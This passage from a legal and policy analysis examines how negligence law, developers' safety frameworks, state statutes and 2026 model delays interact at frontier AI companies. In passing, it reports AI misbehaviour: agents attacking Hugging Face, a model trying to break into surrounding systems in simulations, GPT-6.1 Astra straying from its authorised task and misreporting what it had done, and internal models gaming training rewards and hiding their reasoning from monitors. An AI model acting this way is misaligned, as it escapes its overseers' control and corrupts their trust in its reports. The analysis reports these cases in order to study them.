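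Companies' own frameworks may matter more than NIST's because they are more specific about dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and all twelve policies set capability thresholds that call for new safeguards. Another developer that released a frontier model without any such threshold would depart from a fairly clear custom. A custom about what developers should do once a model reaches a threshold is much harder to find, because the policies differ in their thresholds, safeguards and exceptions.

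A plaintiff could combine one clause of Anthropic's policy with evidence of industry custom. In it, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's performance if it has strong evidence that the competitor reduces a risk significantly better, by a method Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Under the tug case, a careful company must do nearly the same. If a rival had a cheap, effective filter and Anthropic had made no effort to match it, an injured person could cite both the law and Anthropic's promise.

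Courts may also give frameworks more credit than they deserve. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, studied the codes of conduct, training and reporting systems that American companies set up to prevent wrongdoing. In many areas of law, a company with an "effective" programme faces less liability. Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduce wrongdoing, and growing evidence that they do not. A company can easily copy the visible features of an effective programme, and courts have trouble telling afterwards whether a programme worked.

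Companies that profit from misconduct can then buy protection with a programme that changes nothing, while honest companies add expensive procedures because going without them would look bad. Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to prevent violations. Her main evidence comes from criminal sentencing, company law and employment discrimination. Unlike a diversity course, a safety framework involves evaluations that outsiders can sometimes rerun. But under all three frameworks, release depends on executives judging the results acceptable, and outsiders cannot test that judgment in the same way.

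### What California and New York require

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must cover subjects such as capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights, but the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

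The law also requires a developer to produce a report before each release of a powerful new model and to notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, as Anthropic explained when endorsing the bill. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or complies with its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

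New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties will run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have applied something like the negligence standard by statute, before any injury occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

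Neither act lets an injured person sue over a broken framework, but she might use the violation in a negligence case. California presumes carelessness when a defendant breaks a statute and causes the kind of injury the statute exists to prevent. SB 53 targets incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Victims of a huge cyberattack could therefore make this argument, though a court might reject it because the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general. The tenant poisoned by drain cleaner could not, because a single poisoning is not the kind of injury SB 53 exists to prevent.

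### Why a duty to keep promises favours vague ones

A developer deciding whether to publish a specific promise has to consider the day when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Call the chance of that day q, the cost of keeping the promise K and the cost of breaking it B. The developer will do whichever is cheaper, so the promise has an expected cost of

q × min(K, B).

A hypothetical developer promises to test for at least eight weeks before every release. There is a 30 per cent chance that a rival's launch will make keeping the promise cost an extra $50 million. If breaking the promise led only to a $1 million fine, the developer would break it when the rival launched, and the promise's expected cost would be $300,000. If lawsuits and lost customers raised the cost of breaking it to $30 million, the developer would still break it, but the expected cost would be $9 million. If breaking it cost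 $60 million, the developer would keep it, at an expected cost of $15 million.

A promise to "test appropriately" costs almost nothing in any of these cases, because nobody can show that the developer broke it. Stronger enforcement therefore discourages developers from making specific promises, though it makes them more likely to keep the ones they do make. The developer in the example would publish the eight-week rule only if the trust it earned from customers, staff or regulators was worth more than the expected cost.

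The fines in California and New York are too small to have much effect on their own. A state lawsuit, a negligence claim that uses the violation, or a public scandal would cost a developer far more. The EU's AI Act allows larger fines, up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, for breaches by providers of general-purpose models. SB 53 also lets a developer revise its framework instead of breaking it, so a developer can drop an inconvenient commitment if it accepts the embarrassment of explaining the change. Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that companies cannot abandon commitments "quietly", but the law does little more than that to hold companies to them.

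Developers' lobbying suggests that they do not find these duties very burdensome. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and in June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the California and New York laws and a pending Illinois bill into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A single national rule would also spare developers from having to follow different state rules, so their support only partly reflects what they think of the duties themselves.

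### Have the promises become vaguer?

Anthropic's record of its revisions allows a rough test.

| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Evaluate at least every three months, with a sixfold safety buffer | Evaluate every six months, with informal estimates of future capability |
| February 2026 | Hold a model back until the safeguards for its capability level are in place | Publish an assessment of the risk, and delay only in certain competitive situations |
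| April and July 2026 | Automated-research threshold in a single phrase about compressing two years of progress into one | A long definition with a cost test, a baseline and a required cause |
| July 2026 | Show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance | Show them to at least 200 employees |

The October 2024 change fits the prediction well. Anthropic (2026) lists the company's shortfalls in the policy's first year, including finishing a round of evaluations three days late. The company concluded that it needed more flexibility. If it had promised only to evaluate "regularly", the delay would not have been a shortfall. But the change came more than a year before SB 53 took effect, so a legal duty to follow the framework cannot explain it.

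The 2026 changes are mixed. The definition of automated research became longer and more exact, although phrases such as "observe or expect" still leave the decision to Anthropic. The rule about 200 employees is more precise than the one it replaced but also easier to meet. A developer with a duty to keep its promises benefits as much from making easy promises as from making vague ones, and counting the numbers in a framework would not show how easy its promises are.

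OpenAI's April 2025 revision raised similar doubts. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as strengthening the requirements for reducing risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

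In the clearest response to the law, Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep two documents, one for legal compliance and one voluntary. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic became the first major AI company to detail its plans for SB 53 when it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what best practice should be. OpenAI did the same in May 2026, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains that the voluntary document may define catastrophic risk differently from the legal one.

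A company that keeps its voluntary safety document separate from its binding one can more easily be ambitious in the voluntary document, because it can argue that SB 53 obliges it to follow only the binding one. Its lawyers can also keep the binding document as close as possible to the legal minimum. The separation does not protect the company against negligence claims, because a jury can compare its conduct with either document.

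### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy then allowed Anthropic to deploy a model well short of the next threshold, or one that had crossed it if the required safeguards were in place. Williams and Freund (2026) note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote had always allowed exceptions. In 2023 the footnote covered only an extreme emergency, but the policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

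Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for removing the commitment. First, evaluations could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as protecting its model weights from the most capable nation-states. Anthropic discusses the lack of expected regulation but does not mention liability.

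Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he began pushing for it in February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law. His main complaint is that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, which would have badly hurt the company and, in his view, done little for the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

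Anthropic's silence about liability is weak evidence that liability didn't drive the change to its safety policy, because a company is unlikely to announce that it weakened such a policy on legal advice. The timing is better evidence. Work on the change started before SB 53 existed, and Anthropic had already moved its obligations under that law into another document by the time the change took effect. Liability may have played some part, but the stated reasons are enough to explain the decision.

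Karnofsky's account still matters for liability because it is rare testimony from inside a frontier developer that attaching a heavy penalty to a finding puts pressure on the people who make it. The penalty he describes came from the company's own policy. The pressure would presumably grow if a court or regulator strictly enforced such a policy.

Candour about a framework can also create evidence. Karnofsky concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". One critic replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that Anthropic was bound to pause, and called the change a broken promise. Karnofsky writes that his views are his own, but under federal evidence rules, an employee's statement about his own work can count as the company's. A lawyer arguing that Anthropic had misled the public would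 start with Karnofsky's concession, and Anthropic would cite the footnote and its stated right to revise the policy.

### The allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had decided to treat the model as High in cybersecurity. The group said the framework required safeguards against misalignment, to keep such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

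OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe this model had the second ability. The 2025 critique of the framework had interpreted it much as the watchdog did, with cybersecurity as the category that triggers these safeguards. The allegation therefore rests on a reasonable reading of the text, but that doesn't establish a violation, because a company may sincerely have meant something narrower than it wrote.

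The dispute does show how ambiguity can help a developer. The watchdog would have had no case if the framework had clearly stated the condition about independence. If it had clearly applied the safeguards to every model rated High, OpenAI's only defence would have been that it had changed its mind. Because the wording was ambiguous, the company could settle its meaning after deciding to release the model. A jury in a negligence case would not have to accept that interpretation, and could ask whether a careful developer would have added the safeguards whatever the framework meant.

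### The White House accord

A stronger custom may come from Washington. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

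A company that misses the deadline will not be negligent for that reason alone, because the commitment is voluntary and not required by statute. But a plaintiff could point out that five competitors had an auditor and the defendant did not. The accord could also affect developers that never signed it, if its practices become industry custom.

How much it adds will depend on the January standards. If they require only that a company have a team and an auditor, every signatory can comply without changing any release decisions, and Krawiec's objection will apply in full. If they specify which evaluations an auditor must check and what access to the models it must have, courts will finally have a fairly precise benchmark for judging a developer's conduct. An injured person's lawyers would then request the auditors' reports among their first documents, including any warnings the company had decided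 not to act on.

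## Have developers delayed or withheld models because of legal risk?

OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or withheld several models in 2026. They cited test results, weak security or government orders as the reasons, not fear of lawsuits. The clearest statement that legal uncertainty kept a model off a market comes from Meta and concerns European data protection law rather than negligence.

As with Anthropic's change to its safety policy, a company's silence about liability is only weak evidence that liability played no part in its decision. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that liability influenced a delay. The observer also assumes that a company influenced by liability would keep quiet about it 90 per cent of the time, and that any other company would never mention it. If the company says nothing about liability, the observer's estimate should fall only to about 28 per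 cent (0.27 ÷ 0.97).

After a bad test result, a manager who wants to protect users will hold the model back, and so will a manager who worries only about punitive damages for releasing it despite knowing the result.

### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI's first delays of the summer followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

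Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing Astra, a model that had not been involved in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development, as its Preparedness Framework required for a model that might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, but that the model's safeguards were now good enough for release.

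OpenAI did not mention lawsuits or liability in either statement, and the test results it described were reason enough for caution. By August, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. When OpenAI decided to go ahead, it also had evidence of improvement. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

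OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first. The company acknowledged that this would block some legitimate work by people defending their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). To an outsider, the restriction could look like over-compliance, but a sensible developer might also impose it while learning to tell defenders from attackers.

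Anthropic did not copy OpenAI's pause, although it faced the same American negligence law. It said its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. The companies' different responses do not rule out legal risk as a cause of OpenAI's pause, because OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, which left it with both a greater legal risk and more problems to fix.

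On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI also considered the model's levels of deception high (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

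OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). Customers therefore waited a month or two for an upgrade and could use the existing models in the meantime. Withholding GPT-6.1 probably hurt OpenAI much less than withholding its only product would have, so even a modest concern about safety, reputation or lawsuits could have been enough to prompt the decision.

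The timing of the announcement makes the motive harder to identify. California had served its subpoena on OpenAI in late September, and the heads of AI companies were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. A company in that position would prefer not to release a model with worse test results than the last one, whether or not it was worried about negligence liability.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, outside academics approved of the decision but did not think the public could judge it properly. Fazl Barez of Oxford University wanted independent oversight of how OpenAI had decided. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. If OpenAI had released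 the model and it had injured someone, a plaintiff's lawyer would probably have made the same comparison to faulty brakes.

In November an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The statement fits the events of August and September, but it does not show how long the requirements might delay releases or whether the company's lawyers helped write them.

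### Anthropic's three delays

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described three separate delays, which some news reports conflated. First, Anthropic moved the start of its next frontier model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Second, it paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Third, it limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on the second and third delays, for which he gave no fixed length.

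Amodei said the training delay would give Anthropic time to improve the security of its model weights and its models' alignment. He denied that a specific incident had prompted the delay and said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Associated Press). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related work. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

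The company gave something up by taking these steps, so they were more than an announcement. But the theory of unclear standards mainly predicts that a developer worried about a jury's view of its testing would finish the model and then test it for longer, not delay training. Fear of an accident before release could explain a delay in training, because a company owes reasonable care during training and internal use too, and Hugging Face had shown how such an accident might happen.

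Some of Amodei's wording also seems unlikely to have come from a cautious lawyer. He wrote that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. If someone injured by such a model later sued, their lawyer could use that sentence to show that Anthropic knew what better protection involved. Amodei may have judged candour worth the risk, or the lawyers may have thought the pause itself was the better legal protection.

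Reputation is at least as good an explanation as liability. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and was facing growing criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose after the delay became public. This suggests that a developer can announce a delay without its shares falling, but it does not prove that investors welcomed the delay, since Amodei's essay contained other news and share prices move for many reasons.

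In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a reputational strategy. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rival companies become more interested in the practice once they learn why they lost the recruit. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers. On this account, Anthropic can gain from being careful even if no court requires it. But Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and has an interest in presenting its decisions this way.

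### Models that staff do not want to release

Mills reported for Axios on 24 November that the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that some staff wanted them to stop training new ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. She describes models that exploit flaws in their training rewards and sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

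The employees feared losing control of the models and worried that executives would put profits before safety. If fear of liability were making executives too cautious, one would expect the opposite complaint. The employees' accounts are anonymous and don't identify a model that missed a release date, so they are better evidence of disagreement inside the companies than of a delay.

Keeping a model internal would spare a developer product liability claims and most misuse, but a third party whose computers the model attacked could still sue for negligence, as Hugging Face might have done. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point about safety, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

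The risk of punitive damages gives executives a legal reason to listen to written warnings from these employees. Only the executives' own records could show whether that risk affected their decisions.

### Delays that governments caused

The clearest legal cause of a model withdrawal in 2026 was a government order. Fortune (2026) reported that on 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, and the models returned on 1 July, after customers had been without access for 19 days.

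Later that month the Trump administration, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approved access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). OpenAI limited the initial release. The request was not a formal order, but OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to a competitor.

Neither case involved negligence. Courts often award damages for negligence years after an injury, while the Commerce Department took two products off the market within days, without waiting for an injury. A developer deciding whether to release a model next week has good reason to worry more about government action than about a negligence suit.

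The two cases do involve another kind of legal uncertainty. In August the administration briefed some companies on a framework for reviewing models before release, but Axios reported that the companies still did not know how long a review would take or what level of risk would count as a national concern. A developer might therefore delay a model because it cannot predict the government's decision. Outsiders would not be able to tell this from a delay caused by an unclear standard of care.

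Government pressure also makes it harder to tell whether legal risk caused the later delays. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay Astra. OpenAI may have wanted to show restraint before the government imposed it. After June, researchers can't assume that American developers considered only customers, rivals and courts when choosing release dates.

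### Models that Meta kept out of Europe

In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not offer its next multimodal Llama model, which could handle images as well as text, in the European Union "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its main concern was how the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applied to training models on Europeans' posts. A month earlier Ireland's regulator had asked the company to pause that training.

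Meta still planned to release the model in the United Kingdom, which had kept almost the same data protection law after leaving the EU. The company said it saw less uncertainty there. If that was its real reason, the UK and the EU got different products because Meta found UK regulators easier to predict.

Meta also had a reason to exaggerate. It was campaigning for looser European rules, and the threat of losing a product puts pressure on regulators. Its later behaviour supports both explanations. In December 2024 European data protection authorities gave more detailed guidance on using personal data to build AI models, and in April 2025 Meta announced that it would train on Europeans' public posts after all. But under the terms of Llama 4, released that month, people living in the EU and companies based there still may not use its multimodal models, although Europeans may use products that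 others build with those models.

Meta's decision to withhold a model from the EU is good evidence that a developer may hold back a model when it cannot predict the law, but it is poor evidence of how developers respond to American negligence law. Meta could leave out the EU and sell everywhere else, while an American developer that feared juries would have to give up its home market to avoid them. The GDPR also lets regulators fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover without showing that anyone was injured, whereas a negligence claim requires an injury.

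### Limits on young users after lawsuits

Fear of liability probably affected who could use chatbots more than whether developers released models. Character Technologies announced new protections for users under 18 in October 2024, within about a day of being sued in *Garcia*. On 29 October 2025, it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, and would limit those conversations to two hours a day until then.

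The Raine family sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. A week later, OpenAI promised to add parental controls to ChatGPT within a month, and it introduced them on 29 September. The controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the chatbot is unavailable and turn off some features.

The suits probably had some influence, since both companies responded quickly with new limits that addressed the kind of harm the families alleged. But a company sued over a teenager's death learns of a danger and faces bad publicity as well as possible damages, and any of these could have led it to act.

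Character Technologies attributed its ban mainly to news reports and questions from regulators. That explanation is plausible, since in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission had ordered it, OpenAI and five other companies to provide information about how their chatbots affect children. California passed its law on companion chatbots in October, and two senators proposed a national ban on such chatbots for minors the day before the company's announcement. The company also waited a year after *Garcia* was filed, which suggests that the lawsuit alone did not cause the ban.

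The pressure from lawsuits has since increased. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI alone faced more than 20 pending suits by June 2026. It also reports that courts had rejected attempts to defend chatbots under Section 230, the American law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Developers may respond with more limits on particular users and subjects, much as Mercedes-Benz restricted where its driving system could operate.

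### Filings, lawyers and other evidence of motive

A company that sells shares must warn investors about important risks, so its securities filings may show whether it is concerned about liability. Before Anthropic made its filing public, an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that failures of the company's models could lead to legal liability, tighter regulation and slower deployments. The analyst advised investors to look for information on whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases. In August, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report, based on anonymous sources, that the prospectus would describe public hostility to AI as a key risk.

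Warnings of this kind are poor evidence of why a company delayed a particular model. Companies list many risks partly to protect themselves from investors who might later claim they weren't warned. A statement that lawsuits could hurt the business would show only that Anthropic had thought about liability, which any large company does. The filing would be direct evidence only if it connected a specific delay or restriction to the damages the company expected to pay.

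The technology chief of a large Wall Street hedge fund told VandeHei and Allen that if AI agents broke into his firm's systems, his first call would be to its general counsel. This suggests that developers have reason to fear lawsuits from businesses as well as from injured individuals, but it doesn't show how developers have responded to that fear.

The documents from Meta's researchers are better evidence of motive, because they record lawyers' reasons for wanting changes. But the lawyers' advice concerned research on teenagers, not when to release a product. To show that legal risk delayed a model, a similar document would need to record lawyers recommending the delay and managers accepting it. Attorney-client privilege would usually keep such a document from the public.

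| Case | Length | Reason given | Other explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra, August 2026 | Two-week training pause; some work held back for longer | Cyber capabilities and weak containment | Liability after the Hugging Face attack; government pressure; reputation |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Never released; a later version followed in November | Worse results on two safety evaluations | Subpoena and possible lawsuits; White House meeting; reputation |
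| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Security and alignment | Reputation; government pressure; liability |
| Anthropic pauses general releases, November 2026 | No fixed length | Misuse classifiers not good enough | Liability for misuse; reputation; government pressure |
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 19 days | Commerce Department order | None needed |
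| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Staged release | Government request over security | Caution after the order to Anthropic |
| Meta withholds multimodal Llama models from the EU, from July 2024 | Still in the terms for Llama 4 | Unpredictable regulation | Pressure on European regulators; cost of compliance |
| Character Technologies bans open-ended chats for minors, November 2025 | No fixed length | News reports and regulators' questions | Lawsuits; proposed laws; reputation |
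| OpenAI adds parental controls, September 2025 | No delay to a model | Protection of teenagers and people in distress | Lawsuits; regulators; reputation |

A shortage of computing capacity could also explain a delay, since new safeguards and large training runs need the same chips. OpenAI's 20 per cent estimate shows that monitoring uses a lot of computing capacity, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a shortage as the reason for any delay in the table. A company might prefer to cite safety publicly instead of a shortage, just as it might prefer not to mention legal risk.

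The table can include only delays that were made public. If a lawyer persuades a company to drop a medical feature before the public has heard of it, the company has nothing to announce. Public cases therefore probably understate the effect of liability on small features and early projects, which a company can change or drop without the public knowing.

### How to isolate the effect of liability

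Researchers would need a change that made developers more or less liable for one kind of harm while leaving safety, publicity and government pressure the same. They could then compare products exposed to the change with similar products that were not.

Imagine that an American court makes it much easier to sue over medical advice from a chatbot. Before the ruling, developers release new medical features in the United States one week later than in Canada. Afterwards the gap is five weeks. The extra four weeks might come from American politics, so researchers would also look at coding features, which the ruling does not affect. If their gap grew from one week to two over the same period, the estimated effect of the ruling would be

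(5 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 3 weeks.

The estimate would be wrong if the case also produced bad publicity about medical chatbots in the United States, or if developers delayed Canadian releases too because they prefer to launch everywhere at once. Researchers could check for the first problem by studying a ruling on a technical point that newspapers ignored. The second is harder to avoid with frontier models, which usually launch worldwide all at once, so features companies can turn on country by country would make a better test.

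Internal records could settle more about the existing cases. If OpenAI had written down the standard that GPT-6.1 failed before the Hugging Face attack and California's subpoena took place, and applied it as written, those events cannot explain why the model fell short. If OpenAI raised the standard afterwards, it would matter who asked for the change. A request from engineers who had seen the model deceive its users would support the company's explanation, while a request from the legal department that included an estimate of possible damages would be direct evidence of a legal motive, which the public record lacks.

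## Which legal changes would make the standard clearer, and what would they cost?

Some proposals would specify in advance what reasonable care requires. Others would leave the standard vague but change which side has the burden of proof, or make the developer liable for harm even if it was careful. Almost all would also change how much a developer expects to owe, so even a clearer rule could lengthen or shorten testing.

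### Writing the standard into statute

California nearly enacted a standard of care for AI developers in 2024 with SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. Early versions required a developer to give "reasonable assurance" that its model would not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. In August Wiener replaced that phrase with "reasonable care", according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

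It is debatable which phrase was vaguer. "Reasonable assurance" had no history in negligence law, although auditors use it to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence. "Reasonable care" was long established in negligence law, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argued that developers already owed it, so the bill largely clarified an existing duty. But courts had never applied "reasonable care" to testing an AI model, so developers could learn very little from the new wording alone.

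The bill's list of factors for courts to consider would have helped more. It covered the quality of a developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an earlier version that also referred to standards bodies and to practices generally recognised by academic and nonprofit experts. Neither list set a passing threshold or a minimum amount of testing.

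Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei counted "clarifying the standard of care" among the bill's benefits. But Anthropic had also asked for an amendment that made the bill clarify the standard less. Brookings explains that the original bill let the attorney general sue over careless practices before any harm occurred, while the amended bill allowed a suit only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. The amendment protected developers from a regulator's second-guessing, but it also meant that no court would rule on how much testing was enough until after a disaster or a near miss.

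Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, called the bill's rules reasonable but argued that developers should also be strictly liable.

If SB 1047 had become law, the comparison with rivals would probably have made developers' practices more alike, as the national standard did for doctors. The factor on investigating risks would have given developers some credit for thorough investigation, which ordinary negligence law does unreliably. The list of factors might also have made court decisions somewhat easier to predict. In the worked example, greater predictability lengthens testing when a developer starts out very unsure of the standard, but nobody can say how large the effect of the list would have been. Developers would also have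 had to publish a redacted safety protocol and pay for an annual audit.

### Safe harbours for certified developers

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began as an unusually strong one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a March 2025 version that gave a developer immunity from civil claims if a private organisation approved by the attorney general certified its model. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the immunity covered personal injury and property damage unless intentional misconduct caused the harm. It might therefore have protected a developer that recklessly ignored a danger.

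By May 2025 the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A jury would start by assuming that the developer had been careful, but the injured person could present evidence that it had not.

The difference matters because immunity lets the certifier decide how much testing is enough. In the worked example, testing costs the developer $10 million a week. When the developer is very unsure what a court will require, with a standard deviation of six weeks, it tests for 6.3 weeks and expects to spend about $94 million on testing and damages together. It would therefore accept any certificate that gave it immunity for less than about 9.4 weeks of testing. A certifier that required nine weeks would waste money on testing beyond the ideal of 6.9 weeks. If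 another certifier required only five, the developer would choose that one, and victims would bear the remaining $74 million of expected harm. Under a rebuttable presumption, the developer would still have some reason to test for longer than five weeks, because a jury could reject a lax certificate.

The drafts tried to prevent certifiers from competing to be lenient. Pillsbury reports that certifiers would have had to be independent of the industry, report every year to the legislature and the attorney general, and renew their status every three years. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the predictability but warned lawmakers to be careful about who decides whether a company has made a genuine effort. Frazier, writing in AI Frontiers, doubts that there are enough qualified independent auditors and fears "accountability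 theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of improving safety.

Fathom, which favours independent verification, replies that leaving the standard to juries would be worse. It expects the field to change so much before a case reaches a jury that companies will probably learn nothing from the result about what reasonable care should be. It wants experts to keep the standard up to date while injured people keep their right to sue. This is a good argument for a presumption of reasonable care, but it doesn't justify immunity.

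SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 under a new title, "Independent verification organizations", according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes it as a framework for independent assessments of AI's safety risks. The 2025 drafts are therefore a better guide to how a safe harbour works than to what California now offers. Even an assessment with no formal legal effect could become evidence of care or part of industry custom.

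In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a narrower safe harbour, the RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect a developer from claims over errors its model makes when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use it at work. The developer would have to publish a model card and the model's design specifications, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. Few other proposals would directly reward a developer for publishing more.

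### Strict liability for catastrophes

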